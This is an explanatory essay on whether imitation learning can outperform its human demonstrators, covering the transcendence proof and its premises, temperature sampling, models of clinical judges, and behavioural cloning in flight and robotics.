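# Whether imitation learning can exceed the competence of its human demonstrators

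## What imitation learning is and what it means to exceed a demonstrator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to produce the outputs that someone else, the *demonstrator*, produced in the same situations. The demonstrator might be a chess player whose games a website has stored, or the writer of a web page. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", even when the demonstrator's skill is low. During training, the system is scored only on how closely its outputs match the recorded ones, not on how well they work. The *ceiling claim* is that such a system therefore cannot outperform its demonstrators. The course notes *AlphaGo* state it this way: "the network can only be as good as the humans it imitates".

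The question matters because researchers have proposed imitation as a safe way to build capable AI. They reason that a system that does what a person would do is easier to trust than one that pursues a goal by whatever means work. The proposal helps only if the imitator can do the work people want done.

### Copying moves and copying text

People have played over a billion games on Lichess, a free chess site that records them. Each game is a sequence of positions, each paired with the move a person made in it. A program can learn from these pairs to predict the move from the position. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In one position, the policy might give a knight move 60 percent, a bishop move 30 percent and a queen move 10 percent.

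*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, describes the method as collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy (usually a neural network), choosing a *loss* (a number that measures the gap between predicted and recorded actions), and adjusting the network to minimise the loss.

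Maia is a chess program of this kind. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine versions of it, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players of similar strength. Lichess measures strength by a rating that rises after a win and falls after a loss, and changes more when the result is a surprise. The average rating is 1525, and about one player in ten is above 2000. Maia's designers asked "What move will a human at this skill level play?" instead of asking what move should be played, as chess programmers normally do.

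Written text also consists of situations and actions, though less obviously. The situation is the text so far and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so every page on the web supplies hundreds of small demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains that the standard training objective for language models is behavioural cloning with a particular loss. A language model trained only this way is called a *base model*.

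An imitator can also fall short of its demonstrators. A well-known problem in behavioural cloning is that small errors carry the system into situations the demonstrators never met, where it has no examples to copy and makes more errors. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road.

### The target and the yardstick

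The usual loss for both chess moves and text is *cross-entropy*. For each recorded situation $s_i$, take the probability that the policy gave to the action $a_i$ which the demonstrator in fact took, and average the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Suppose one position occurs a hundred times in the record, and people chose the knight move 60 times, the bishop move 30 times and the queen move 10 times. A policy that gives the moves exactly those shares has a loss of about 0.90 on this position, the lowest possible. A policy that puts 90 percent on the knight and 5 percent on each of the others has a loss of about 1.26. Its loss would be the same even if the knight move won the game and the other two lost it, because the formula doesn't include the game's result. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, makes the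 same point about the text a language model produces: high probability means "typical, not correct", and "no term in its objective refers to the world".

Judging whether an imitator is *better* than its demonstrators therefore requires a second measure that plays no part in the training. This is the *reward*, a number for how good an action or result is, such as a win at chess or a correct answer to a question. The two measures can rank systems very differently. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that beats any human, picked the move that the human had played only 33 to 41 percent of the time, while each version of Maia got above 50 percent on the players it matched best. Maia is the better system by the training target, even though Stockfish is far better at winning games.

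Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, build their definition on this separation. Given demonstrators $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and an imitator $\hat{f}$ that minimises cross-entropy on their data, *transcendence* is the case in which

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

where $R$ is average reward over some set of test situations. The imitator must beat the best demonstrator, and it must do so without having seen the reward.

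One more setting comes into play after training. A policy supplies probabilities, and something still has to pick the move. The plain method is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. *Temperature*, written $T$, adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_T(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ they become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at $T = 0.1$ the knight move has 99.9 percent. Temperatures above 1 make the shares more even. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software that offers that setting usually just picks the most likely option every time, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

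*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) states that temperature "does not change what the model knows", but temperature does change how the model behaves. Lowering it requires no reward and no further training, so nothing a low-temperature imitator achieves comes from training on a score. Yet the imitator is no longer a faithful copy, because the people in the record played the knight move 60 times in a hundred and it plays that move nearly always. Someone who holds that imitation means reproducing the demonstrators' behaviour, mistakes included, can fairly say that this is something else. It still counts as imitation learning under the definition at the head of this section, which is based on how the system was trained.

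### Four standards of "better than humans"

"Better than humans" could mean better than a typical person, a committee or a champion. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, separates four standards for questions that have numerical answers. Write $a$ for the true answer, $\hat{a}_i$ for the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people, and $E$ for the average over all the questions. The imitator's average squared error must then be no larger than:

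1. the average person's error, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ (weak);
2. the error of the averaged answer, $E[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat{a}_i)^2]$ (medium);
3. the error of the best single person, $\min_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ (strong);
4. the error of whoever comes closest on each separate question, $E[\min_i (a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ (super-strong).

An invented example shows how they differ. Three people, A, B and C, estimate the heights of three church towers in metres. A lives beside the first tower, B beside the second and C beside the third. People write more about what they know, so half of the recorded answers for each tower come from the person who lives beside it and a quarter from each of the others. The imitator is trained to predict the recorded number with squared error as its loss, so it learns to give the average recorded answer for each tower.

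| Tower | True height | A | B | C | Average of A, B, C | Closest person | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 101 | 110 | 104 | 105 | 101 | 104 |
| Second | 60 | 65 | 59 | 65 | 63 | 59 | 62 |
| Third | 80 | 76 | 76 | 82 | 78 | 82 | 79 |
| Average squared error | | 14 | 39 | 15 | 12.7 | 2 | 7 |

The average person's error is 22.7 (the mean of 14, 39 and 15). The imitator's error is 7, which is lower than that average and lower than the errors of the averaged answer and the best single person, A. The imitator fails the super-strong standard by a wide margin, because for each tower somebody knows the height almost exactly.

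If B guesses 122 for the first tower instead of 110, the averaged answer's error rises to 31.3. The imitator's error rises to 18 because it has copied some of B's mistake, while A's stays at 14. The imitator now passes the weak and medium standards but fails the strong one. The averaged answer was harder to beat than A before the change and is easier to beat after it, which is why Cunningham says that the medium and strong standards cannot be ranked. The four standards also cannot be strictly ranked at the top. If two people miss by five metres in opposite directions, their averaged answer is perfect, so an imitator that misses by one metre beats both of them on that question but loses to their average.

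Cunningham thinks imitation can clearly meet the first three standards by averaging away noise and combining what different people know. He finds the super-strong standard the most interesting. Meeting it would require something more, such as filling in answers between those people have given, starting from better assumptions than theirs, or drawing on knowledge they use but cannot state.

Transcendence, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is the strong standard with reward in place of error. They compare a model with the people in its training data, who need not be the best humans at the task. A chess program that learned from players rated below 1000 could beat every one of them and still lose to most players on Lichess. That result would refute the ceiling claim as stated, but it would be little evidence about whether imitation can surpass the best humans.

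### Speed, cost and consistency

All four standards concern the quality of answers. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that an imitator is "not in general intended to outperform the expert in terms of solution quality". They see other advantages in imitation. An imitator works when no human is available, and where the demonstrator is a slow algorithm, a compact network trained on the algorithm's decisions can make similar ones in a fixed amount of time and memory.

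Whether speed counts as competence depends on how competence is measured. Speed does not raise the score on an untimed exam. On Lichess, a player whose clock runs out loses the game, so a copy that made the same moves as its demonstrator, but faster, would win some games that the demonstrator loses. Cost works similarly, since a hundred cheap copies can take on a job that one expert has no time for, even if no copy knows anything the expert does not.

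Consistency is harder to separate from quality. People give different answers to the same question on different days, and Cunningham argues that a system that always gives the same answer has a substantial advantage for that reason alone. But consistency is an advantage only if the answer is good.

### When the answer key is human judgement

Many tests of AI systems use human labels as the correct answers. Suppose labellers mark which of 1,000 photographs contain a dog and get 30 wrong. A system that labels every photograph correctly will score 97 percent, because it disagrees with the labellers on those 30, while a system that has learned to repeat their errors will score 100 percent. Since the highest possible score means full agreement with the labellers, no score on such a test can show that an imitator is more accurate than they are.

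Systems do sometimes beat a "human baseline" on such tests. Cunningham offers two explanations: the system may be more consistent than individual humans, or the answer key may come from experts while the baseline comes from amateurs. Neither explanation implies that the system is better than the people who wrote the key. For some tasks, such as interpreting a sentence, there may be no better answer than the human one, because a sentence means roughly what people take it to mean. But when the task is to identify dogs in images, a tester could take new photographs of known dogs, or blur clear ones, so that the correct answer doesn't depend on what a labeller saw in the image. Cunningham found little evidence of superhuman imitation, which he attributed partly to the benchmarks. Chess is a popular testing ground partly because its rules determine who won, so the result doesn't depend on human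 judgement.

### Where imitation stops

Two other families of methods can also start from human behaviour, and they exceed it by different means. The first tries to work out what the demonstrator wanted. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour makes sense, then searches for the policy that earns the most of it. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A behavioural clone learns to turn right at a certain junction because the human driver did, and has no guidance at a junction the driver never visited. A robot that infers the goal might notice that the driver favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and look for other roads like them. It might well find a faster route than any in the record. However, the inference is unreliable because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward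 of zero for everything, for example, makes every route equally good and so fits any driver's behaviour.

Textbooks and surveys usually classify inverse reinforcement learning as a form of imitation, but we need to separate the two when asking whether the demonstrator's competence limits imitation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a system using inverse reinforcement learning can outperform the demonstrator, but the improvement comes from searching for a better policy, which copying does not include.

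In *outcome-based training*, a system learns from the results of its actions, whether or not a person would have acted the same way. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, was first trained to imitate expert moves and then played against itself. Silver (2016) writes that this self-play moves the policy towards "winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. For comparison, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network did, but lost to the self-taught player within the first 24 hours of that player's training. Because the networks shared a design, their different training explains the result. This shows that outcome-based training can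 overtake imitation at Go, but not whether the imitating network was better or worse than the people it copied.

Some methods combine imitation learning with learning from reward. For example, one can rank the demonstrations by reward, keep only the best tenth and clone those. Each training step is then pure imitation, but the reward determines which demonstrations the system imitates, so a system that beats the average of the original demonstrators this way has not done so by imitation alone.

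Commercial chatbots also combine imitation with other kinds of training. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both initial training on general text and later supervised fine-tuning as relying mainly on imitation. Fine-tuning often uses model answers written by paid workers, and Cunningham still counts this as imitation, though of a smaller and perhaps less expert group. When people instead rate the system's own answers and training pushes it towards high ratings, it learns to produce answers people approve of, which may differ from what they would have written. A chatbot that outperforms experts after that kind of training is therefore weak evidence against the ceiling claim. Base models, and programs like Maia that learn from human records alone, are a fairer test.

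## The argument that imitation cannot exceed its source

Suppose a chess player wins 60 percent of her games against a certain group of opponents. A program that copies her perfectly chooses every move with the same probabilities as she does, so it also wins 60 percent against them. To win more, it would have to play differently, and then it would no longer be a perfect copy. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training language models, Verma (2026) writes that a model that imitates a demonstrator "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". Verma argues that more demonstrations do not help, because the demonstrations "define the ceiling".

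Almost by definition, a system that imitates a single demonstrator cannot exceed that person's competence. But most records come from many people, and it is less obvious that a system that learns from all of them cannot outperform the best of them. Zhang and colleagues proved that it cannot under certain assumptions.

### The proof

There are $k$ demonstrators, with policies $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Whenever a situation $x$ comes up, chance picks one of them, each with equal probability, and that person responds. The record therefore contains each response $y$ with the demonstrators' average probability:

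$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

The imitator $\hat{f}$ is ideal, meaning it has unlimited data and can represent any policy. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted shares equal the recorded shares, as with the knight, bishop and queen moves earlier, so $\hat{f}$ ends up identical to $\bar{f}$.

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ in situation $x$. A policy's average reward in that situation is $\sum_y f(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. The policy's probabilities enter this sum only as multipliers, which is what it means for reward to be *linear* in the policy. The average of several policies therefore earns the average of their rewards, and the same is true over any set of test situations:

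$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. This is Proposition 1 of the paper.

Suppose an imitator learns from three demonstrators who answer 50, 60 and 80 percent of questions correctly. For each question, it in effect picks one of the three at random and answers as that person would. Over 300 questions, it answers about 100 in the manner of each and gets about 50 + 60 + 80 = 190 right. Its score is about 63 percent, which is better than two of the demonstrators but well below the third. It could match the best only if all three were equally good.

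The imitator in the church-tower example beat the best person partly because it gave the *average* of the recorded heights, a number that perhaps nobody had written down. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only imitators that pick one of the recorded answers at random, as a language model does at temperature 1. Suppose A, B and C had each supplied a third of the answers for every tower. An imitator that picked at random would have an average squared error of 22.7, the mean of their three errors, as the proof requires. One that averaged the answers would have an error of 12.7, lower than A's 14.

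The result does not depend on the imitator being a perfect copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates a known theorem about a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation. The imitator's average reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $4R$ times the squared Hellinger distance between their behaviour over whole tasks, where $R$ is the largest total reward available and the Hellinger distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. That theorem limits only how far the imitator can fall below the demonstrator, but a simple calculation also limits how far it can rise above. If results lie between 0 and 1, and the imitator's play differs from the demonstrator's in no more than 2 games out of 100, their average results differ by at most 0.02 in either direction. An imitator can therefore beat its demonstrator by a wide margin only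 if it often behaves differently.

### Whole games

Proposition 1 is about single responses. A game of chess takes dozens of moves, and the reward comes only at the end, so it matters how much of the game the imitator can observe.

The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained read the list of all the moves so far. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. A perfect predictor of this kind therefore produces every complete game $g$ as often as the record does. If the players contributed equal numbers of games against the same opponents, and the imitator now faces those opponents too, then

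$$\hat{P}(g) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i(g)$$

and the earlier proof goes through with whole games in place of single responses. The imitator behaves as though it had picked one player at the start and stayed with that player. If only one of the three ever opens by pushing an edge pawn, then once the imitator has pushed that pawn, all its later predictions come from that player's games. With players who average 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 per game, it again averages 0.63.

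An imitator that sees only the current position cannot consistently imitate one player, because it does not know how the game began, so it may open like one person and finish like another. Suppose Ana always reaches a winning endgame and then spoils it, while Ben never reaches one but would win any he was given. Both lose every game. An imitator is then trained on what each of them would do in every position. If the opening and the endgame each count as a single decision, the imitator opens like Ana half the time and finishes like Ben in half of those games, so it wins a quarter of its games.

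This happens only because Ben was asked about positions he never reaches. In a record of the games he and Ana really played, every move in a winning endgame is Ana's, so the imitator learns to spoil those endgames and loses every game too. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves a general theorem that covers this case. Suppose a player is picked at random for each game, and a policy that sees only the position plays each move in proportion to how often the players chose it there. On average, the policy will reach the same positions and make the same moves as often as the players do. Average reward depends only on these frequencies, so the policy's average reward equals the players' average and cannot exceed it. Training on recorded moves with cross-entropy produces this policy.

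The individual games may still look different. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, one policy repeats an action a fixed number of times and then stops, while its position-only counterpart stops at random but makes the same number of moves on average.

Their theorem also requires that what happens next depend only on the current position and move, and that the imitator play under the same conditions as the people in the record. A change of opponents can violate the second requirement. If weak opponents had sometimes let Ben reach a winning endgame, the record would show him winning it. Against stronger opponents who never let him reach one, Ana and Ben would both still lose every game, but the imitator could win some by combining her openings with his endgames.

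### What the argument assumes

The mathematics is sound, so the ceiling claim depends on its premises. There are five:

1. The imitator draws its outputs exactly as it learned them. Lowering the temperature breaks this premise.
2. Every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. This fails if people write mostly about what they know.
3. Test situations resemble those in the record. A question that no demonstrator has answered breaks this, because the record does not settle what the imitator will do.
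4. The imitator has no other knowledge. A model that has read a medical library before it learns to copy a first-year student breaks this.
5. The imitator's displayed output is all the ability it has. This fails if a system has to work out the good move in order to predict that a weak player will miss it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several of these are simplifications. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the second and third as conditions and examines what becomes possible when each is dropped.

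The second premise is stricter than necessary for the proof. Suppose the three demonstrators supply 10, 10 and 80 percent of the answers to every question. The imitator then scores 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.64 = 0.75, still below the best demonstrator's 0.8, and no other fixed shares would take it past 0.8. To pass 0.8, the shares have to vary by question so that more of the answers come from whoever is good at that question. Even then, if the other premises hold, the imitator's score on each question is a weighted average of the demonstrators' scores, so it cannot beat whoever is best at that question. Varying the shares could therefore take the imitator past Cunningham's strong standard, but it could at most equal the super-strong one.

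The proof concerns only the reward that outputs earn, so it does not use the fifth premise. People often draw the further conclusion that a system trained by imitation *has* no more ability than its demonstrators, and this conclusion does need the premise. A system could satisfy Proposition 1 exactly and still have ability that would appear if it were used differently.

The argument also assumes that the record is a fair sample of what the demonstrators do. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes small models that learn to solve reasoning problems using only those attempts by a teacher model that reached the right answer. If the teacher succeeds 30 percent of the time, eight attempts at a problem will include at least one success 94 percent of the time, so even an unreliable teacher can supply good examples for most problems. On a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test,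 the small models were more reliable than the teacher was across all its attempts. Checking the answers adds information about outcomes, so this does not show that imitation alone can exceed its source. But people also do some filtering before anyone collects their work. A mathematician publishes the proof that worked and discards the failed attempts, so a system that copies published proofs is imitating her best work.

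It can also be unclear who the demonstrator is. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) points out that behavioural cloning in robotics assumes a person can do the task through the robot. In its tests, skilled operators steering a robot by remote control succeeded at most once in ten tries at jobs such as carrying a plate of loose tomatoes. When software blocked or adjusted their risky commands, they succeeded 70 to 90 percent of the time. Robots that learned from these assisted attempts, with the same software still running, succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time. The robots far outperformed the unaided operators but not the operators and software together, so this case contradicts the ceiling claim only if the demonstrator is the person alone.

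### Who claims a ceiling, and how firmly

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) makes a claim nearly as strong as Verma's. It says that without a reward or some other correcting signal "there is no mechanism to improve beyond the expert's limitations", and that the quality of the demonstrations sets a performance "ceiling" even for perfect imitation. The claim about perfect imitation agrees with the proof, but the claim that no mechanism exists goes further, since lowering the temperature can remove some errors without a reward.

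Verma's main example is a model that did worse than the people it copied, which is a common result of imperfect copying and does not illustrate a ceiling. Verma's team trained the model on thousands of records of people using a search engine, many of whom judged their first results too thin and searched again. The model learned to write tidy queries, but when its own first search went badly, it answered anyway. Imitators can also fall short because small errors build up, as with the drifting self-driving car. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) credits Ross and colleagues with the first formal account of this problem, in 2011. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once a system acts for itself. These failures are good reasons to add other kinds of training, but they don't show how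 well a better imitator could do.

Another version of the claim limits an imitator's methods rather than its score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that an idealised model trained on worked solutions until its behaviour settles uses only strategies that those solutions demonstrate. But a student who knows only their teacher's three methods can still outscore the teacher by choosing the right one more often. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions unlike the training problems, a model in the paper's experiments that had learned only from demonstrations beat models trained by reinforcement learning.

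*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues that what a model can learn from demonstrations is limited by what they contain, not by imitation itself. Copying demonstrations gives a model no signal to discover a behaviour that is entirely absent from them. But the same training can teach a model things it would almost never have produced alone if the demonstrations come from a long search or a stronger model. The paper also notes that language models give some probability to a great many possible texts, so saying that a model "never" produces a behaviour means in practice that it does so too rarely for the behaviour to be found.

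The best-known statements of this argument are more cautious. In their paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues wrote that human data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner", meaning systems that learn only to reproduce expert decisions. AlphaGo Master, also described in the paper, used human data and then improved through self-play, and it beat leading professionals 60 games to 0.

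In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that imitating humans "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. "Likely" and "many" leave room for exceptions. Their argument is quite different from the proof. They say that useful human data is running out and that it cannot contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet. They also describe an "impenetrable ceiling", but for systems trained on human ratings rather than for imitation, because such systems cannot learn a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate.

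Silver and Sutton therefore argue that imitation alone is a poor way to reach superhuman ability, while Verma holds that it cannot exceed the demonstrator's ability at all. A chess program that learned only by copying and then beat every player in its training data would refute Verma's claim but be consistent with Silver and Sutton's.

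## Averaging out one demonstrator's errors

Lowering the temperature breaks the first premise of the ceiling argument, and a single demonstrator is enough to show what follows. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who knows the best action in every situation but is sometimes careless. With probability $\rho$ the person picks blindly from all the available actions, and otherwise takes the best one. If there are $n$ actions and only one is best, then

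$$P(\text{best}) = (1-\rho) + \frac{\rho}{n}, \qquad P(\text{each other action}) = \frac{\rho}{n}$$

The best action is more likely than any other by a margin of $1-\rho$, so an imitator that learns these probabilities and always takes the most likely action will always act optimally, unlike the demonstrator. Proposition 3 of the paper states that for any $\rho$ between 0 and 1, there is a temperature at and below which the imitator outperforms its demonstrator.

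Suppose there are ten options and $\rho$ is 0.3. The person takes the best action with probability 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 and each of the other nine with probability 0.03. At temperature 1 the copy is also right 73 percent of the time, as Proposition 1 requires. At temperature 0.5 it is right 98.5 percent of the time, and near zero it is right every time. The copy can do this without being told which action is best, because it only has to learn which one the person takes most often. Even if $\rho$ were 0.95, the best action would have a probability of 14.5 percent against 9.5 percent for each of the others, so an ideal copy near zero temperature would always be right, although its demonstrator was right only about one time in seven. A real copy would need a lot of data to detect such a small difference.

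Small error rates matter more in long tasks. A chess player who blunders on 2 percent of her moves will get through a 40-move game without a blunder only about 45 percent of the time, since $0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$. A copy that blunders on 0.5 percent of moves will do so 82 percent of the time. The two would choose differently on only 2 percent of moves, but that is enough to change more than half of all games, so their results could be very different.

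With numerical answers, averaging can happen during training, as in the church-tower example. Suppose someone's guesses for a 100-metre tower average 104 metres, with a standard deviation of 6. Their average squared error is the square of the constant error plus the variance, or 16 + 36 = 52. The copy learns to answer 104 every time, which removes the variance but keeps the four-metre constant error, so its squared error is 16. Cunningham gives this as one reason why a copy of a single inconsistent person can beat that person.

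### Models of judges

Psychologists tested this idea on experts long before anyone trained a language model. In these studies, a judge rates each case, such as a patient, from several numerical cues. A researcher finds the weighted sum of the cues that best matches the judge's ratings. The researcher doesn't use the true outcomes to choose the weights, so this is behavioural cloning with a very simple policy. Replacing the judge with the formula is called *bootstrapping*.

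Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explained why the formula might do better than the clinician it imitates. A clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue or distraction change how he rates an identical case, while the formula always gives the same rating. But the formula misses anything valid in the clinician's thinking that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a combination of two test scores that means more than either score separately.

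The *lens-model equation* separates these two effects. It measures accuracy by correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the true outcomes. $R_e$ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the cues. $R_s$ measures how closely the judge's formula reproduces the judge's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, and $C$ is the correlation between the first formula's errors in predicting the outcomes and the second's errors in predicting the ratings.

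The equation follows from splitting the ratings into a part that the judge's formula predicts and a remainder, and splitting the outcomes in the same way. If the ratings and outcomes each have a standard deviation of 1, their predictable parts have standard deviations of $R_s$ and $R_e$, and their remainders have $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$. Least-squares fitting leaves both remainders uncorrelated with the cues, so the overall correlation is the sum of the contributions from the predictable parts and the remainders.

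The model of the judge keeps the predictable part of the ratings and drops the remainder. For the model, $R_s$ is 1, so its accuracy is $r_m = G R_e$. Subtracting the judge's accuracy gives

$$r_m - r_a = G R_e (1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The model outperforms the judge when this expression is positive. The first term is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from the formula, and the second is the accuracy the judge gains if those departures contain valid information. If the departures are pure noise, $C$ is zero and the model outperforms the judge whenever the model's accuracy is above zero.

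Goldberg tested this with 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using only the patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Averaged over the psychologists, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologists lose 0.31 × 0.23 = 0.07 by departing from their formulas and gain back 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05, so the model is ahead by a little under 0.03. With a $C$ of about 0.13, the psychologists would have matched the model.

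| | Judge's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 judges' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The last row supports the explanation that models beat judges by removing inconsistency. Averaging 29 people's ratings had already removed much of it, and modeling the averaged ratings brought no further gain. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and at one the typical judge clearly beat the model, by 0.20 to 0.13. There $C$ was 0.19, so the judges' departures from their formulas were unusually informative. Goldberg also built models from some of the cases and tested them on the rest, and the models were still generally more accurate than the judges.

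Later reviews found the same pattern, with a modest average gain. Camerer's 1981 review concluded that models of judges work well across different kinds of task. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 task settings and put the models' average accuracy at 0.64, against 0.55 for the judges. They caution that a proper test requires new cases, which many of the original studies did not use. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, covered 52 tasks and left out studies in which judges received feedback. The model was more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the uncertainty range for the expert figure includes zero. The gain was zero for four weather-forecasting tasks. The equation gives that result for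 any judge who follows a formula almost perfectly, because the model has almost no inconsistency to remove.

Whether the model outperforms the person it imitates can depend on how well the researcher builds it. Dawes describes an apparent exception in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly and their models 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers beat their own models. But some of the financial ratios used as cues had a few extreme values, which distort a weighted sum. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the models to the same judgments, 72 percent of the models beat their officers.

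Dawes reports that Bowman, who studied managers' decisions in 1963, explained the success of these models as Goldberg did, by saying that the model extracts a person's underlying policy from variable behaviour. But Dawes also gives evidence from a formula that copied nobody. It gave equal weight to University of Oregon applicants' exam scores, grades and college selectivity, and had a correlation of 0.48 with how professors later rated them as graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 of the 111 students. Some of the advantage of a judge's model may therefore come from the researcher's decision to use a weighted sum, which suits many such tasks and which the judge did not supply. This breaks the ceiling argument's fourth premise (no other knowledge) as well as its first.

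### The clean-up effect

Engineers saw the same phenomenon in the 1990s, when they trained programs on recordings of people operating machines, and called it the *clean-up effect*. Bratko writes in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* that the programs had occasionally outperformed the people they copied in every domain studied, including balancing a pole on a moving cart, flying a simulated aircraft and operating a crane.

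In the flying experiments described in Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001), three people each flew the same route 30 times in a simulator, from take-off to landing. The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot because the pilots did the same things differently, such as holding altitude with the throttle or with the elevators. Each autopilot consisted of *decision trees*, which select an action through a series of tests on quantities such as airspeed and angle. In one simplified tree for turning left, the autopilot banks until the wings tilt more than 8 degrees, then stops rolling.

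A tree that fits the recording too closely has extra branches for each of the pilot's mistakes. *Pruning* removes these branches and leaves the most common action in that kind of situation, much as a very low temperature would. Bain and Sammut write that inconsistency and inattention caused many spurious actions in the recordings, that pruning apparently removed their effects, and that the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly.

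This is weaker evidence than the studies of judges, because smooth flight is not a score and they do not report how much better the autopilot flew than its pilot. They also used some information about results, though only to decide how simple the trees should be. They tested each version in the simulator and kept pruning until the autopilot could no longer control the plane.

The same studies found that clones were brittle. Bratko reports that the methods did not reliably produce a working clone from a given recording, and that clones often performed badly when the task changed. Bain and Sammut explain that the clones' rules link situations directly to actions, with no representation of what the actions are for. In a situation outside the recordings, a clone "can fail entirely". Removing the pilot's slips from familiar situations does not help a clone in unfamiliar ones, whereas a pilot who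 drifts off course still knows where the runway is.

In a better-known example, *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008), an expert pilot flew a remote-controlled helicopter through manoeuvres such as loops, flips and rolls. No attempt was perfect, but the flaws varied between attempts. A program treated each recorded flight as a noisy version of the single path the pilot intended, flown at slightly different speeds. It lined the flights up in time and estimated that path. The helicopter then flew every manoeuvre better than the pilot had in the demonstrations.

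Estimating the path resembles imitation, and it works by averaging out one person's errors. The researchers could also add their own knowledge, for example that a flip should stay in one place. The program then used optimisation to fly the path. It learned how the helicopter responds to its controls and searched for the inputs that would keep it closest to the path, which didn't have to match the pilot's. The helicopter therefore shows that a pilot's flawed flights can be used to work out a better flight than any of them, but it does not show that a behavioural clone of the pilot would have flown it.

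### Learning from wrong labels

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses a simpler example in Sana's podcast interview *Rethinking AI's power and limits*. Asked whether AI systems need something like AlphaGo's self-play to go beyond human knowledge, he replied that self-play may well be a missing component but that he doubted it was entirely necessary. He described training a network to recognise handwritten digits when half the answers in its training data are wrong.

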